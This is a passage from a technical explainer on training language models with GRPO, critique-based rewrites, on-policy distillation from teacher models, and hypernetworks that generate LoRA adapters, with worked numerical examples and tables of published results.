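Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for mathematical reasoning, is a common way to train on any of these rewards. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward the student can expect from each point in an answer. GRPO saves the memory this network would take up. The student writes a group of *G* rollouts for the same prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the prediction. The advantage of rollout *i* is its distance from that average, measured in standard deviations:

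$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the student attempts the pictures problem four times. A judge gives 7 to each of two correct but poorly explained solutions, 4 to one whose only error is in the last sum, and 2 to one that miscounts Peter's pictures and never corrects the mistake. The mean is 5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 18, so the sample standard deviation is the square root of 18/3, or about 2.45.

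| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 41 | 7 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Ends in 41 | 7 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Correct up to the last sum, then 31 | 4 | −1 | −0.41 |
| Wrong from Peter's pictures onwards | 2 | −3 | −1.22 |

Only relative scores matter. If the judge gave higher scores of 9, 9, 6 and 4, the advantages would be the same. Real runs use many more than four rollouts. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually takes far more samples per prompt than older methods, because each sample is meaningful only in comparison with the others.

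Training then changes the weights to increase the following quantity, which *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out token by token:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout *i*, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the student's current probability for token *t* divided by its probability when it wrote the rollout. The ratio starts at 1. Training tends to raise it when the advantage is positive and lower it when the advantage is negative. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so moving further in the favored direction doesn't improve the objective. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that started at a probability of 0.50 gets no further push from this batch once it reaches 0.60. Standard GRPO also penalizes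 the student for moving too far from a reference model, usually the student before reinforcement learning.

For a single token, the first update is an SFT step multiplied by the advantage. Suppose the student gave three possible tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and wrote the first. SFT would change their logits in proportion to +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20. An advantage of 0.82 makes these changes slightly smaller, while an advantage of −1.22 reverses and enlarges them. With a step size of 0.1 applied directly to the logits, the first token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.516 in the good rollout and falls to 0.477 in the worst one. Real training updates the model's weights instead, so each step also affects other tokens and prompts.

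Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, because the judge scores the rollout as a whole and GRPO has no network to divide the credit among tokens. The correct steps before the mistaken 31 therefore get −0.41 too. The method still works because the other rollouts share many of those steps. If the rollouts are equally long and begin with the same words, the correct statement that Peter drew 8 pictures receives 0.82 + 0.82 − 0.41, or 1.22 in total, while 31 receives only −0.41. An opening phrase that all four rollouts share receives a total of zero. Comparing the rollouts can thus roughly locate an error that can't be found from any single score, but only if the rollouts differ where the error occurs. Having the judge score each step allows more precise credit assignment. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that a token's advantage in this version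 is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow.

Both divisions in GRPO cause problems. Dividing by the length spreads the penalty for a bad rollout over its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer is pushed down less than each token in a short one. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores nearly agree. With scores of 7, 7, 7 and 6, the last rollout gets an advantage of −1.5, a stronger push than the rollout that scored 2 received in the earlier group, even though a one-point difference may be only noise in the judge's scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) credits Liu and colleagues with identifying both biases. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, so the advantages in the table would be 2, 2, −1 and −3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends this variant when answers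 keep getting longer without getting more accurate.

### Training on corrected drafts

Unlike a score of 4, a written critique can show the student what to change. To train on critiques, developers usually have a model rewrite the draft to follow the critique, then train the student on the rewrite, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tested the idea with people as the critics, using a method they called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). A student with 6.1 billion weights attempted short Python exercises, and the team collected programs that failed their tests. In one example, a program was supposed to add up every other number in a list but added up all of them. A person explained the mistake and how to fix it, a second model called the refiner rewrote the program, and the student trained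 on the rewrite if it passed the tests. The refiner was a copy of the student fine-tuned on 44 human corrections.

The final dataset contained only 78 programs. The table shows how often the student's first attempt passed the tests on 100 other exercises.

| Training data | Critic | First attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | None | 22% |
| Corrections written by people | None | 33% |
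| Rewrites by the refiner (ILF) | People | 36% |
| Rewrites by InstructGPT, best version | InstructGPT | 25% |

The benchmark's own solutions were also correct, but they didn't help. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewrites were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the student would have written. The same argument supports using on-policy data. ILF's lead over human corrections is too small to mean much on 100 exercises.

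InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote critiques that were less accurate than those written by humans and covered fewer of the bugs. It also did the rewriting in that experiment, so it is unclear from the result which task it did badly. The researchers expected the gap between human and model critics to narrow as models improved.

By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was good enough to both critique and rewrite another model's drafts. In *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) had it review 25,000 drafts from Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. For each draft, GPT-4 Turbo listed weaknesses, suggested changes, gave a score and wrote an improved version. Their method, Self-Refinement Tuning, trains the student on the whole sequence of draft, critique and rewrite, so unlike ILF's student, it learns to criticise and correct its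 own work.

The student then continues without GPT-4 Turbo. It drafts, criticises and rewrites answers to new instructions, and the team keeps the pairs of draft and rewrite in which the student scored the rewrite higher. They train the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the rewrite more probable relative to the draft without a separate reward model.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate of the version with 70 billion weights rose from 9.6% to 20.2% after the first stage and 25.8% after the second. These figures overstate the improvement because the trained model could revise its answers, its answers were about 70% longer than the original model's, and the judge was closely related to its critic. Its score on school mathematics problems, which have definite answers, barely changed, from 73.0%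 to 73.9%.

Training on the critiques as well as the rewrites helped. In a test of models with 13 billion weights against GPT-3.5, the original model won 78.9% of comparisons, a student trained only on the rewrites won 84.2%, and one trained on both won 88.7%. Self-criticism was less reliable for the smallest model. After the second stage, its average over four benchmarks fell by a point, and its agreement with human preferences dropped from 74.4% to 68.2%.

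A more recent approach uses hints instead of rewritten answers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used it in 2026 to train its programming model Composer 2.5, starting from the open model Kimi K2.5. As Lambert describes it, a judge checks the student's attempts for common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. The student usually predicts a better continuation with the hint in its context, so training moves its probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with it. This applies the critique where the mistake occurs, whereas SFT on a rewrite trains on the whole answer. Lambert gives no figures for how much the hints improved Composer 2.5.

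## How can a teacher grade every token the student writes?

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher model uses its own probabilities to grade each token. A judge gives one score for the whole answer, and Cursor's hints cover single spots. The teacher can grade every token in a single reading, including the tokens after a mistake.

Song and Zheng trace the motivation to DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011 in which an expert labels the situations that the learner reached. The worst-case growth in proportion to ε*T*², mentioned earlier, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a student trained on fixed examples goes wrong with probability ε at each token and never recovers. A mistake at the first of *T* tokens spoils all *T* of them, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled tokens is therefore at most

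$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon (T-1) + \dots + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With one mistake per 10,000 tokens, the limit is about 50 spoiled tokens in a 1,000-token answer and about 200 in a 2,000-token answer. If training on its own mistakes teaches the student to recover within five tokens, the limits fall to about 0.5 and 1. A language model may not be able to demonstrate such recoveries, though, and the student may not learn them accurately.

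### The training loop

Training repeats four steps, which Thinking Machines Lab implemented as follows:

1. The student writes rollouts for a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each rollout and returns its own probability for each of those tokens. It writes nothing, so one pass through the network per rollout is enough.
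3. The program subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. The difference is the token's advantage.
4. A reinforcement learning update changes the student's weights according to these advantages.

The lab describes this as a one-line change to an existing reinforcement learning program, because the teacher can replace the reference model that many such programs already use. The prompts don't need known correct answers. The rollouts don't have to be complete, since each token's grade depends only on the text up to that point.

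The loop minimizes the reverse KL on the student's own text:

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta}\left[\sum_t \sum_{v} P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \frac{P_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the student's rollouts, *v* runs over the vocabulary, and *T*(*v* | …) is again the teacher's probability. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, this loss equals the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. The four steps estimate the inner sum from the one token that the student wrote:

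$$A_t = \ln T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The table applies this formula to the pictures problem, with invented probabilities. For simplicity, it treats each number as one token.

| Token in the student's answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, for Peter's pictures | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| 31, after 5 + 8 + 28 = | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.09 |
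| 31, repeated in the closing sentence | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |

In the earlier GRPO example, every token of this rollout received −0.41. Here nearly all of the penalty falls on the wrong sum. The closing sentence also contains a wrong number, but it receives little penalty because that number is predictable after "5 + 8 + 28 = 31". Thinking Machines Lab observed the same pattern with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities produced penalties on the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but almost none on the wrong final answer.

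This formula grades each token on its own, even though an early token can steer the answer towards text that the teacher would rarely write. A more general version adds the advantages of later tokens, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$A_t^{(\gamma)} = \sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} A_{t'}$$

Setting γ to 1 gives the mathematically complete credit for an early choice, but it can also penalize a correct token for low scores later in the answer. If the three tokens in the table were the whole answer, the correct 8 would receive 0.25 − 4.09 − 0.02, or −3.86. Song and Zheng cite a test in which γ = 1 produced much larger updates and quickly destroyed the variety in the student's output, while an intermediate value worked better. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from any value above zero and uses zero.

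### One token, several tokens or the whole vocabulary

A single probability per position cannot show which number should replace 31. Suppose that after the last equals sign the student gives probabilities of 0.60 to 31, 0.30 to 41 and 0.10 to 36, and the teacher gives the same numbers 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The table shows how strongly training pushes the student's score for each number.

| Token the student wrote | Push on 31 | Push on 41 | Push on 36 |
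|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | −1.64 | +1.23 | +0.41 |
| 41 | −0.71 | +0.83 | −0.12 |
| 36 | +1.38 | +0.69 | −2.07 |
| Average, weighted by the student's probabilities | −1.06 | +1.05 | 0.00 |

When the student writes 31, the update also wrongly raises the probability of 36. Nothing in the signal identifies 41 as the replacement, so the update distributes the gain according to the student's own probabilities. Similarly, when the student writes 36, the update raises the probability of 31. These errors cancel out on average, and the last row shows the update that training on the full vocabulary would give every time. But if the student almost never wrote 41, sampled tokens would rarely reveal that the teacher prefers it.

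A compromise known as top-*k* takes the student's *k* most probable tokens, rescales both distributions to sum to one over those tokens, and computes the reverse KL between them. In the example, the exact reverse KL is 2.33 and the top-2 version is 2.43. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the sampled-token version needs 10,000 of the teacher's probabilities, top-16 needs 160,000, and the full version needs a billion.

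Published results disagree about whether the extra data is worth having. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a study led from Tsinghua University, found that sampled tokens worked about as well as the top 4, 16 or 64. Only top-1 was clearly worse, because a small change in the student can alter which token ranks first and make the signal jump. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's later models, describes sampled-token estimates as noisy and often unstable, and DeepSeek used the full vocabulary. The Tsinghua study tested a student with 1.5 billion weights and a single teacher on mathematics problems, while DeepSeek merged more than ten teachers into a much larger model. Each finding may therefore hold at its own scale.

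DeepSeek made the full version practical by storing the teacher's last internal vector for each token, which is much shorter than the full list of probabilities, instead of the billion numbers. During training, it passes each vector through the teacher's output layer to compute the probabilities as they are used. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that each processor holds only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time.

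Very small teacher probabilities cause another difficulty because their logarithms are large negative numbers. A common remedy is to cap the advantage. Another is to mix the student's probabilities into the target, as Nvidia did in the second stage of distillation for Nemotron 3.5 Super, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). With an equal mixture, the target for 31 becomes 0.305 and the advantage shrinks from −4.09 to −0.68. No token's advantage can then fall below ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Limiting the advantage makes training steadier but slows the correction of serious mistakes.

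### When a stronger teacher does not help

In on-policy distillation, as in SFT on a teacher's text, a stronger teacher is not always better. The Tsinghua team ran a series of comparisons on contest mathematics to investigate why.

In one comparison, the student was the base version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. Both teachers had 4 billion weights and performed about equally well. One was the released Qwen3 model with long reasoning turned off, and the other was a base model that the team had trained with GRPO. The student learned more from the GRPO teacher.

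The team attributes this to compatible "thinking patterns", which it measures by overlap. At each position in the student's text, it lists the tokens, usually 16, to which the student and the teacher each give the highest probability, and calculates the share that appears on both lists. The GRPO teacher started with a higher overlap. The other teacher's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's accuracy stayed lower. The comparison doesn't completely isolate thinking patterns, because the GRPO teacher had trained on the same collection of problems that the team used for distillation, and the team later found that matching prompts in this way is itself an advantage.

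Overlap alone does not make a good teacher. R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B are two of the students that DeepSeek trained on R1's text, and the smaller one improved little when the team used the larger one to teach it. A version of R1-Distill-7B that a third party had improved further with reinforcement learning was a much better teacher. Pairs of Qwen models showed the same pattern. The team concludes that a teacher must have learned something the student has not already met in training, and that a larger model trained on the same data may only fit that data better.

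In a reverse experiment, the researchers used JustRL-1.5B as the student and R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher. JustRL-1.5B is a version of R1-Distill-1.5B that reinforcement learning had made considerably better at mathematics, and distillation erased all the gains. The researchers then repeated the run with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher. Although this model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell to about the same level as in the first run. The two teachers evidently gave nearly the same probabilities on the student's text. These results follow from the loss function, which rewards agreement with the teacher at each token and contains no term for correct answers.

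In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens rose from about 72% to over 91%. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of each model's probability, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on all 16 of the student's most likely tokens. In a failed run, the overlap stayed flat. A developer can therefore watch the overlap for early signs that a run is failing. The overlap is less useful for explaining why a run succeeds, because a student that is learning to match its teacher will almost inevitably come to share its most likely tokens.

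The failed teacher's probabilities were still informative about whole answers. The team averaged the advantage over each rollout and measured how often a correct rollout had a higher average than an incorrect one. The rate was 75% for the failed teacher and 73% for one that succeeded, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the failed teacher produced smaller weight updates. The researchers suspect that its grades for different tokens pushed the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they have not tested this.

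Some newer methods avoid copying a teacher's whole distribution. They transfer only the difference between two models, such as a teacher before and after reinforcement learning. As Song and Zheng describe it, the target starts from a reference version of the student, *R*, and adds the change from one model to the other:

$$Q(v) \propto R(v)\left(\frac{T_{\text{after}}(v)}{T_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

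The constant λ sets how much of the change to transfer, and the values of *Q* are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose that the reference student gives 31 a probability of 0.60 and 41 a probability of 0.40, and that reinforcement learning moved the teacher from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.20 and 0.80. With λ = 1, the student's target is 0.27 and 0.73. The target shifts toward 41, as the teacher did, but stays below the teacher's 0.80 because the reference student favored 31. In a variant called W2S-OPD, the change is the difference between two models that are both smaller than the student.

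### Long answers

The teacher's grades become less reliable as an answer gets longer, because the teacher has to judge the next token after thousands of tokens that it would not have written. In the Tsinghua experiments, a student learned best when its answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. Limits of 500 and 1,000 gave it too little to learn from. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, the overlap dropped sharply late in training. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions first became erratic at the end of its answers, and the problem spread towards the beginning as training continued.

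The team also tested directly whether the teacher could improve the student's answers, by cutting long rollouts off at various points and letting the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuations were correct 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the lead was only 2 points. Some of this decline may occur because less remains to be decided late in a solution. Either way, a teacher that cannot do better from a given point can teach the student little there, which is a serious limitation for programs that work on a task for hours.

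### Preparing the student for its teacher

The Tsinghua team found two ways to improve runs that would otherwise do badly. One is a "cold start", in which the student first trains on the teacher's text. The student was trained with SFT on 200,000 solutions written by the teacher, then with on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other prompts. It started the second stage with a much higher overlap, and finished with higher accuracy, than a student that had only on-policy distillation. The comparison somewhat favours the cold start, since that student also received much more training.

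The other remedy is to use prompts that resemble those in the teacher's fine-tuning. Changing only the instruction around each problem to match the wording in the teacher's training raised accuracy on all three test sets. Using the problems from that training also helped, but it made the student's output much less varied, so the team suggests mixing in problems that the teacher has not seen.

Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, argue for a stricter rule called teacher consistency: the model that writes the SFT text should also be the model that later grades the student. They tested it by combining two teachers in every possible way. These are the percentages of AIME 2024 problems that a Qwen3 student with 8 billion weights then solved:

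| Author of the SFT text | Graded by Qwen3-32B | Graded by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.0 | 66.5 |

Each model's text works best when the same model does the grading, so neither is the better author in general. The differences are small for a contest with 30 problems, and one was only 0.4 points in a similar grid with a smaller student, but the matched pair scored higher in every comparison. Wu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a mismatch can distort the training updates. An upper limit doesn't show that mismatches do harm, so the evidence for that comes from the scores.

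Their rule also made it possible to train without running the teacher at the same time. In Lightning OPD, the student writes one answer to each prompt right after SFT, the teacher grades all the answers once, and the program stores the probabilities. Training then uses these stored values for the teacher's half of the advantage and recalculates only the student's half. Strictly speaking, the text is on-policy only for the first update. The method relies on the student staying close to its starting point, and Wu and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error:

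$$\lVert \nabla J_{\text{on}} - \nabla J_{\text{off}} \rVert \le G\,\sigma_A \sqrt{\chi^2(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\text{SFT}})}$$

The left side is the difference between the updates from fresh and stored rollouts. *G* limits how strongly the weights can affect a token's log-probability, and σ_A limits the typical size of the advantages in a rollout. The last factor measures how far the student has moved from its SFT version, so it begins at zero. In the tests, stored rollouts worked about as well as fresh ones with roughly a quarter of the compute. They also made a mismatch more damaging. Switching from Qwen3-32B to QwQ-32B as the grader lowered the score by 6.8 points with stored rollouts, compared with 3.7 points with fresh ones.

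### Merging several specialists

Developers of large models increasingly use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. Training one model with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once is difficult, because progress on one can undo progress on another. The developer can instead train a separate copy for each field and then distil all the copies into one student. *DeepSeek-V4* expresses the loss as a weighted sum over *N* specialist teachers:

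$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta \,\|\, T_i\big)$$

The weight $w_i$ reflects the importance of each field. The student learns from whichever specialist fits the task, so a mathematics teacher grades mathematics and a programming teacher grades code. According to DeepSeek, this largely avoids the loss of quality that often results from averaging the specialists' parameters or mixing all the tasks in one reinforcement learning run.

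*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on an earlier and larger model, describes eleven kinds of specialist, including teachers for software engineering, office work, web search, chat, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents. Where no specialist existed, an earlier version of the student served as the teacher. Nvidia ran the process twice. After the first merger, it trained new specialists starting from the merged model, then distilled them together with some of the old ones.

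Each batch contained 1,024 prompts with one rollout each, and additional rollouts for the same prompt did not help. GRPO needs several rollouts per prompt because it compares them with each other, but here the teacher grades each rollout on its own. To save time, Nvidia generated, graded and trained on rollouts simultaneously, so the text often came from a slightly outdated student. Nvidia corrected for this by multiplying each token's contribution by the ratio of the newer student's probability for that token to the older student's.

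The Nemotron specialists also had teachers. The general reasoning specialist learned science, mathematics and programming largely from solutions by DeepSeek-V4 models, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b checked the mathematics and science answers. On Apex Shortlist, a set of very hard mathematics problems, this specialist scored 85.4%, while the student it would later teach scored 68.9%.

Nvidia also ran into the compatibility problem. Different groups had trained the student and the specialists in parallel on different SFT data, and merging them gave poor results. A short round of SFT on text from the specialists' training data made the student's answers more like the text the specialists had been trained on. This is consistent with the Tsinghua cold start and the idea behind teacher consistency, although Nvidia kept the SFT very light to avoid disturbing the student's other skills.

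The student learns skills at different rates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few training steps and then declined, so any stopping point favours some skills over others. For that model, Nvidia gave 30% of the training to a teacher for alignment and 20% to each of three teachers for work with images and video. The remaining 10% went to a "self-anchor", presumably a copy of the student that helps preserve what it can already do. The Tsinghua study lists MiMo and GLM-5 among the other models whose developers have adopted on-policy distillation.

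### Teachers that return only text

The companies behind many of the strongest models do not release the probabilities that this method needs. One alternative is to ask such a model to continue an answer that the student has started, which at least produces examples of how to proceed from the student's own mistakes. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, turn the teacher's text into a rubric instead. Their method, ROPD, works as follows:

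1. The teacher writes four answers to a prompt, and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher model reads all twelve and writes between four and twelve weighted criteria that capture what the student's answers lack.
3. The same model checks each student answer against each criterion, without knowing who wrote the answer.
4. The weighted share of criteria that an answer meets becomes its reward, and GRPO updates the student.

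One of their problems asks for an *n* that makes *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 divisible by 2024. No such *n* exists, because the first three terms equal *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. One student answer factored the terms correctly but missed the argument about odd and even numbers. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. The rubric gave them 17 and 5 points out of 22, or 0.77 and 0.23. A judge that gave each answer a single score rated them 0.70 and 0.55, a much narrower gap.

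ROPD does not grade individual tokens, so one might expect it to do worse than a method that does. Hong and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a Qwen3 student with 4 billion weights and compared the average accuracy on four sets of contest problems:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.6% |
| After SFT on the teacher's text | 17.3% |
| After distillation from the teacher's token probabilities | 32.8% |
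| After ROPD | 45.9% |
| Teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.5% |

They attribute the result to the quality of the signal. On a fixed set of answers, the rubric reward was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 90% of the time. The teacher's log-probability was higher for the correct answer only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A plain log-probability is high for any text that is easy to predict, including fluent nonsense. The Tsinghua team's figures of 73% and 75% do not necessarily contradict this result, because that team subtracted the student's log-probability from the teacher's and studied other models.

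The comparison may be unusually unfavorable to token probabilities. The student started in its mode without long reasoning, where it solved 24% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with the teacher's 76%. The Tsinghua team found token grades to be weak in this sort of mismatch. The rubric also explains only part of ROPD's success. In another experiment with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, ROPD reached 65.0% on AIME 2024, while asking GPT-5.2 for one overall score per answer reached 62.5%. The number of teacher answers mattered far more. With one instead of four, accuracy dropped to 47.1%, perhaps because a rubric based on a single solution penalizes other valid approaches.

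### A teacher that has seen the solution

When no suitable stronger model is available, the teacher can be a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. The student writes an answer from the problem alone. The copy is then given that answer along with, for example, a worked solution, and its probabilities are used to grade each token. In the pictures problem, the student gave 31 a probability of 0.60. If the copy's prompt includes the correct total, 41, it might give 31 a probability of only 0.05, for an advantage of −2.48. As with Cursor's hints, training moves the student towards the predictions it would make with the extra information.

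Song and Zheng compare several methods of this type. The three best known differ in what the copy gets to see and in whether its weights change during training:

| Method | What only the teacher sees | Teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) | A reference solution | Fixed at the student's starting point |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) | An expert's demonstration | A moving average of the student's weights |
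| Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) | Feedback on the student's attempt | A moving average, or a blend with the starting weights |

SDPO can use feedback that arrives only after the attempt, such as an error message from a program or the name of a failed test, and it does not need a rewritten answer. The copy processes the attempt again with the error message in its context, and may now assign low probabilities to tokens that looked reasonable before. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded, SDPO can give the copy one of the student's successful attempts as the extra information for grading the others.

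The copy helps only if it can use what it reads. In tests on scientific subjects, students learned more with SDFT than with ordinary SFT and kept more of their earlier abilities, but the smallest model did better with SFT. In medicine, students trained with SDFT still lost some ability to follow instructions.

Showing the copy more of the solution does not reliably help either. In one study that Song and Zheng discuss, hiding part of the solution worked better than showing all of it. A complete solution may follow a different route from the student's, so a sensible step by the student can look wrong. The copy may also give low probabilities to phrases that begin a check of the arithmetic, because it already has the answer, even though the student still needs to check.

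Feedback on several attempts can have mixed effects too. In a programming test, researchers showed the copy a failed attempt as well as a successful one. The student's average success rate over eight attempts rose, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell.

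## Can one network write the weight changes of another?

Self-distillation takes many training steps to train a student to use information that a copy of it has in its prompt. A hypernetwork, which outputs another network's weights, can replace those steps with a single pass that takes a text as input and outputs a LoRA update for a frozen target model. Ha, Dai and Le proposed hypernetworks in 2016. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used one to generate small extra layers for a language model from a written description, and *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) used one to generate LoRA matrices in the same way.

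Low-rank updates make this practical. A rank-8 update for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This reduction matters even more here than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the hypernetwork's output layer needs a weight connecting each entry of its last internal vector to each number it outputs. If that vector has 512 entries, the output layer needs 33.6 million weights for the rank-8 update, compared with 8.6 billion for the full matrix, which is more than many of the models it would adapt have.

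Developers train hypernetworks with one of two losses. If they already have a library of fine-tuned adapters, they can train the hypernetwork *h* to reproduce each adapter $\Delta W_i$ from a description $z_i$ of its task:

$$L_{\text{copy}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_i\,\big|\Delta W_i - h_\phi(z_i)\big|$$

Here φ denotes the hypernetwork's weights. Otherwise, they can add the generated adapter to the frozen target model, with weights θ, and compute the ordinary SFT loss on the task's examples $D_i$:

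$$L_{\text{task}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_i\,L_{\text{SFT}}\big(D_i;\ \theta + h_\phi(z_i)\big)$$

Training backpropagates the loss through the target model and the adapter but updates only φ. *Parametric Skills* (2026) uses this method with a frozen target model to train a hypernetwork that turns written descriptions of skills into adapters.

### An adapter from a task description

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) compared the two losses. Their hypernetwork receives a vector representing the task description, joined to two learned vectors that identify a layer of the target model and a type of weight matrix in that layer. It then computes *A* and *B* for that matrix. The hypernetwork processes all combinations of layer and matrix type as one batch, so it produces the complete adapter in a single pass. The main target model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, for which a rank-8 adapter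 covering two matrices in every attention layer has 3.4 million numbers.

The team built the network in three sizes, which differ mainly in how much they output at a time. The large version has 55 million weights and produces *A* and *B* together. The medium version has 34 million and produces them separately through a shared output layer. The small version has 5 million and produces a single row or column at a time.

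Copying worked well for a small set of adapters that the hypernetwork was trained on. Charakorn and colleagues fine-tuned one adapter for each of nine benchmarks and trained the hypernetwork to reproduce them. The originals averaged 73.3%, the copies between 73.0% and 73.5%, and the model without an adapter 55.8%. Some copies beat their originals. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the fine-tuned adapter lowered the model's score from 72.8% to 69.9%, but the small hypernetwork's copy reached 84.2%. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that imperfect copying removed some of the original's overfitting. When the hypernetwork had to reproduce hundreds of adapters, however, the copies kept only about 65% of the originals' performance.

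However, a hypernetwork trained to copy existing adapters could not produce useful ones for new tasks. The team thinks this is because two fine-tuning runs on related tasks can produce numerically different weights that behave similarly. The copying loss forces the hypernetwork to reproduce these differences, even though it cannot predict them from the task descriptions.

Other weight generators also learn from finished weights. Some use diffusion, as image generators do, but produce weights instead of pixels. Without a task description, such a generator can only produce more weights like those it trained on. Drag-and-Drop LLMs, a 2025 method, takes a batch of example prompts from the new task instead of a description, and the user doesn't need to supply correct answers. It trains on pairs of prompts and finished adapters.

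For new tasks, Charakorn and colleagues used the SFT loss. They trained on 479 tasks with 128 descriptions each and tested on ten benchmarks:

| Method | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 55.8% |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6% |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 61.0% |
| One LoRA trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% |
| Text-to-LoRA, small | 65.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA, large | 67.7% |

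Most of this improvement does not depend on the description, since one fixed LoRA, the same for every benchmark, provides 10.5 of the large version's 11.9 points. The benchmarks also resemble the training tasks, since most consist of multiple-choice questions. The two programming benchmarks are a stricter test because none of the training tasks involved programming. The large hypernetwork beat the fixed LoRA on one (51.9% to 48.1%) and trailed it slightly on the other (39.2% to 39.6%).

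An adapter generated from a task description can also perform much worse than one trained on examples when there is a lot to learn from the examples. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, an adapter fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training data reached 92.6%, compared with 66.5% for the generated one. Charakorn and colleagues found that results on new tasks improved as the number of training tasks increased, so training on a wider range of tasks might narrow such gaps.

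A hypernetwork can also generate a new adapter for each input instead of one for each task. Charakorn and colleagues tried this with an older method, Hyperdecoders, and got 67.3%, about the same as with descriptions. *MoEGen* (2026) generates adapters per input by selecting a few short "expert codes" and expanding them through a shared hypernetwork. Adding an expert requires storing only another code, not an entire adapter.

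### An adapter from a document

A task description contains a sentence or two about what to do. A document may contain hundreds of facts, and a useful adapter has to preserve them. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork with 309 million weights for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. The frozen target model reads the document, and the program records its internal vectors at every layer.
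2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors gather information from the recorded vectors through attention. The result is eight summary vectors, however long the document is. This design is called a Perceiver.
3. An output layer converts each summary vector into one row of *A* and one column of *B*, which gives an adapter of rank 8.
4. The program cuts a long document into chunks, generates an adapter for each and stacks them. Five chunks therefore produce an adapter of rank 40.

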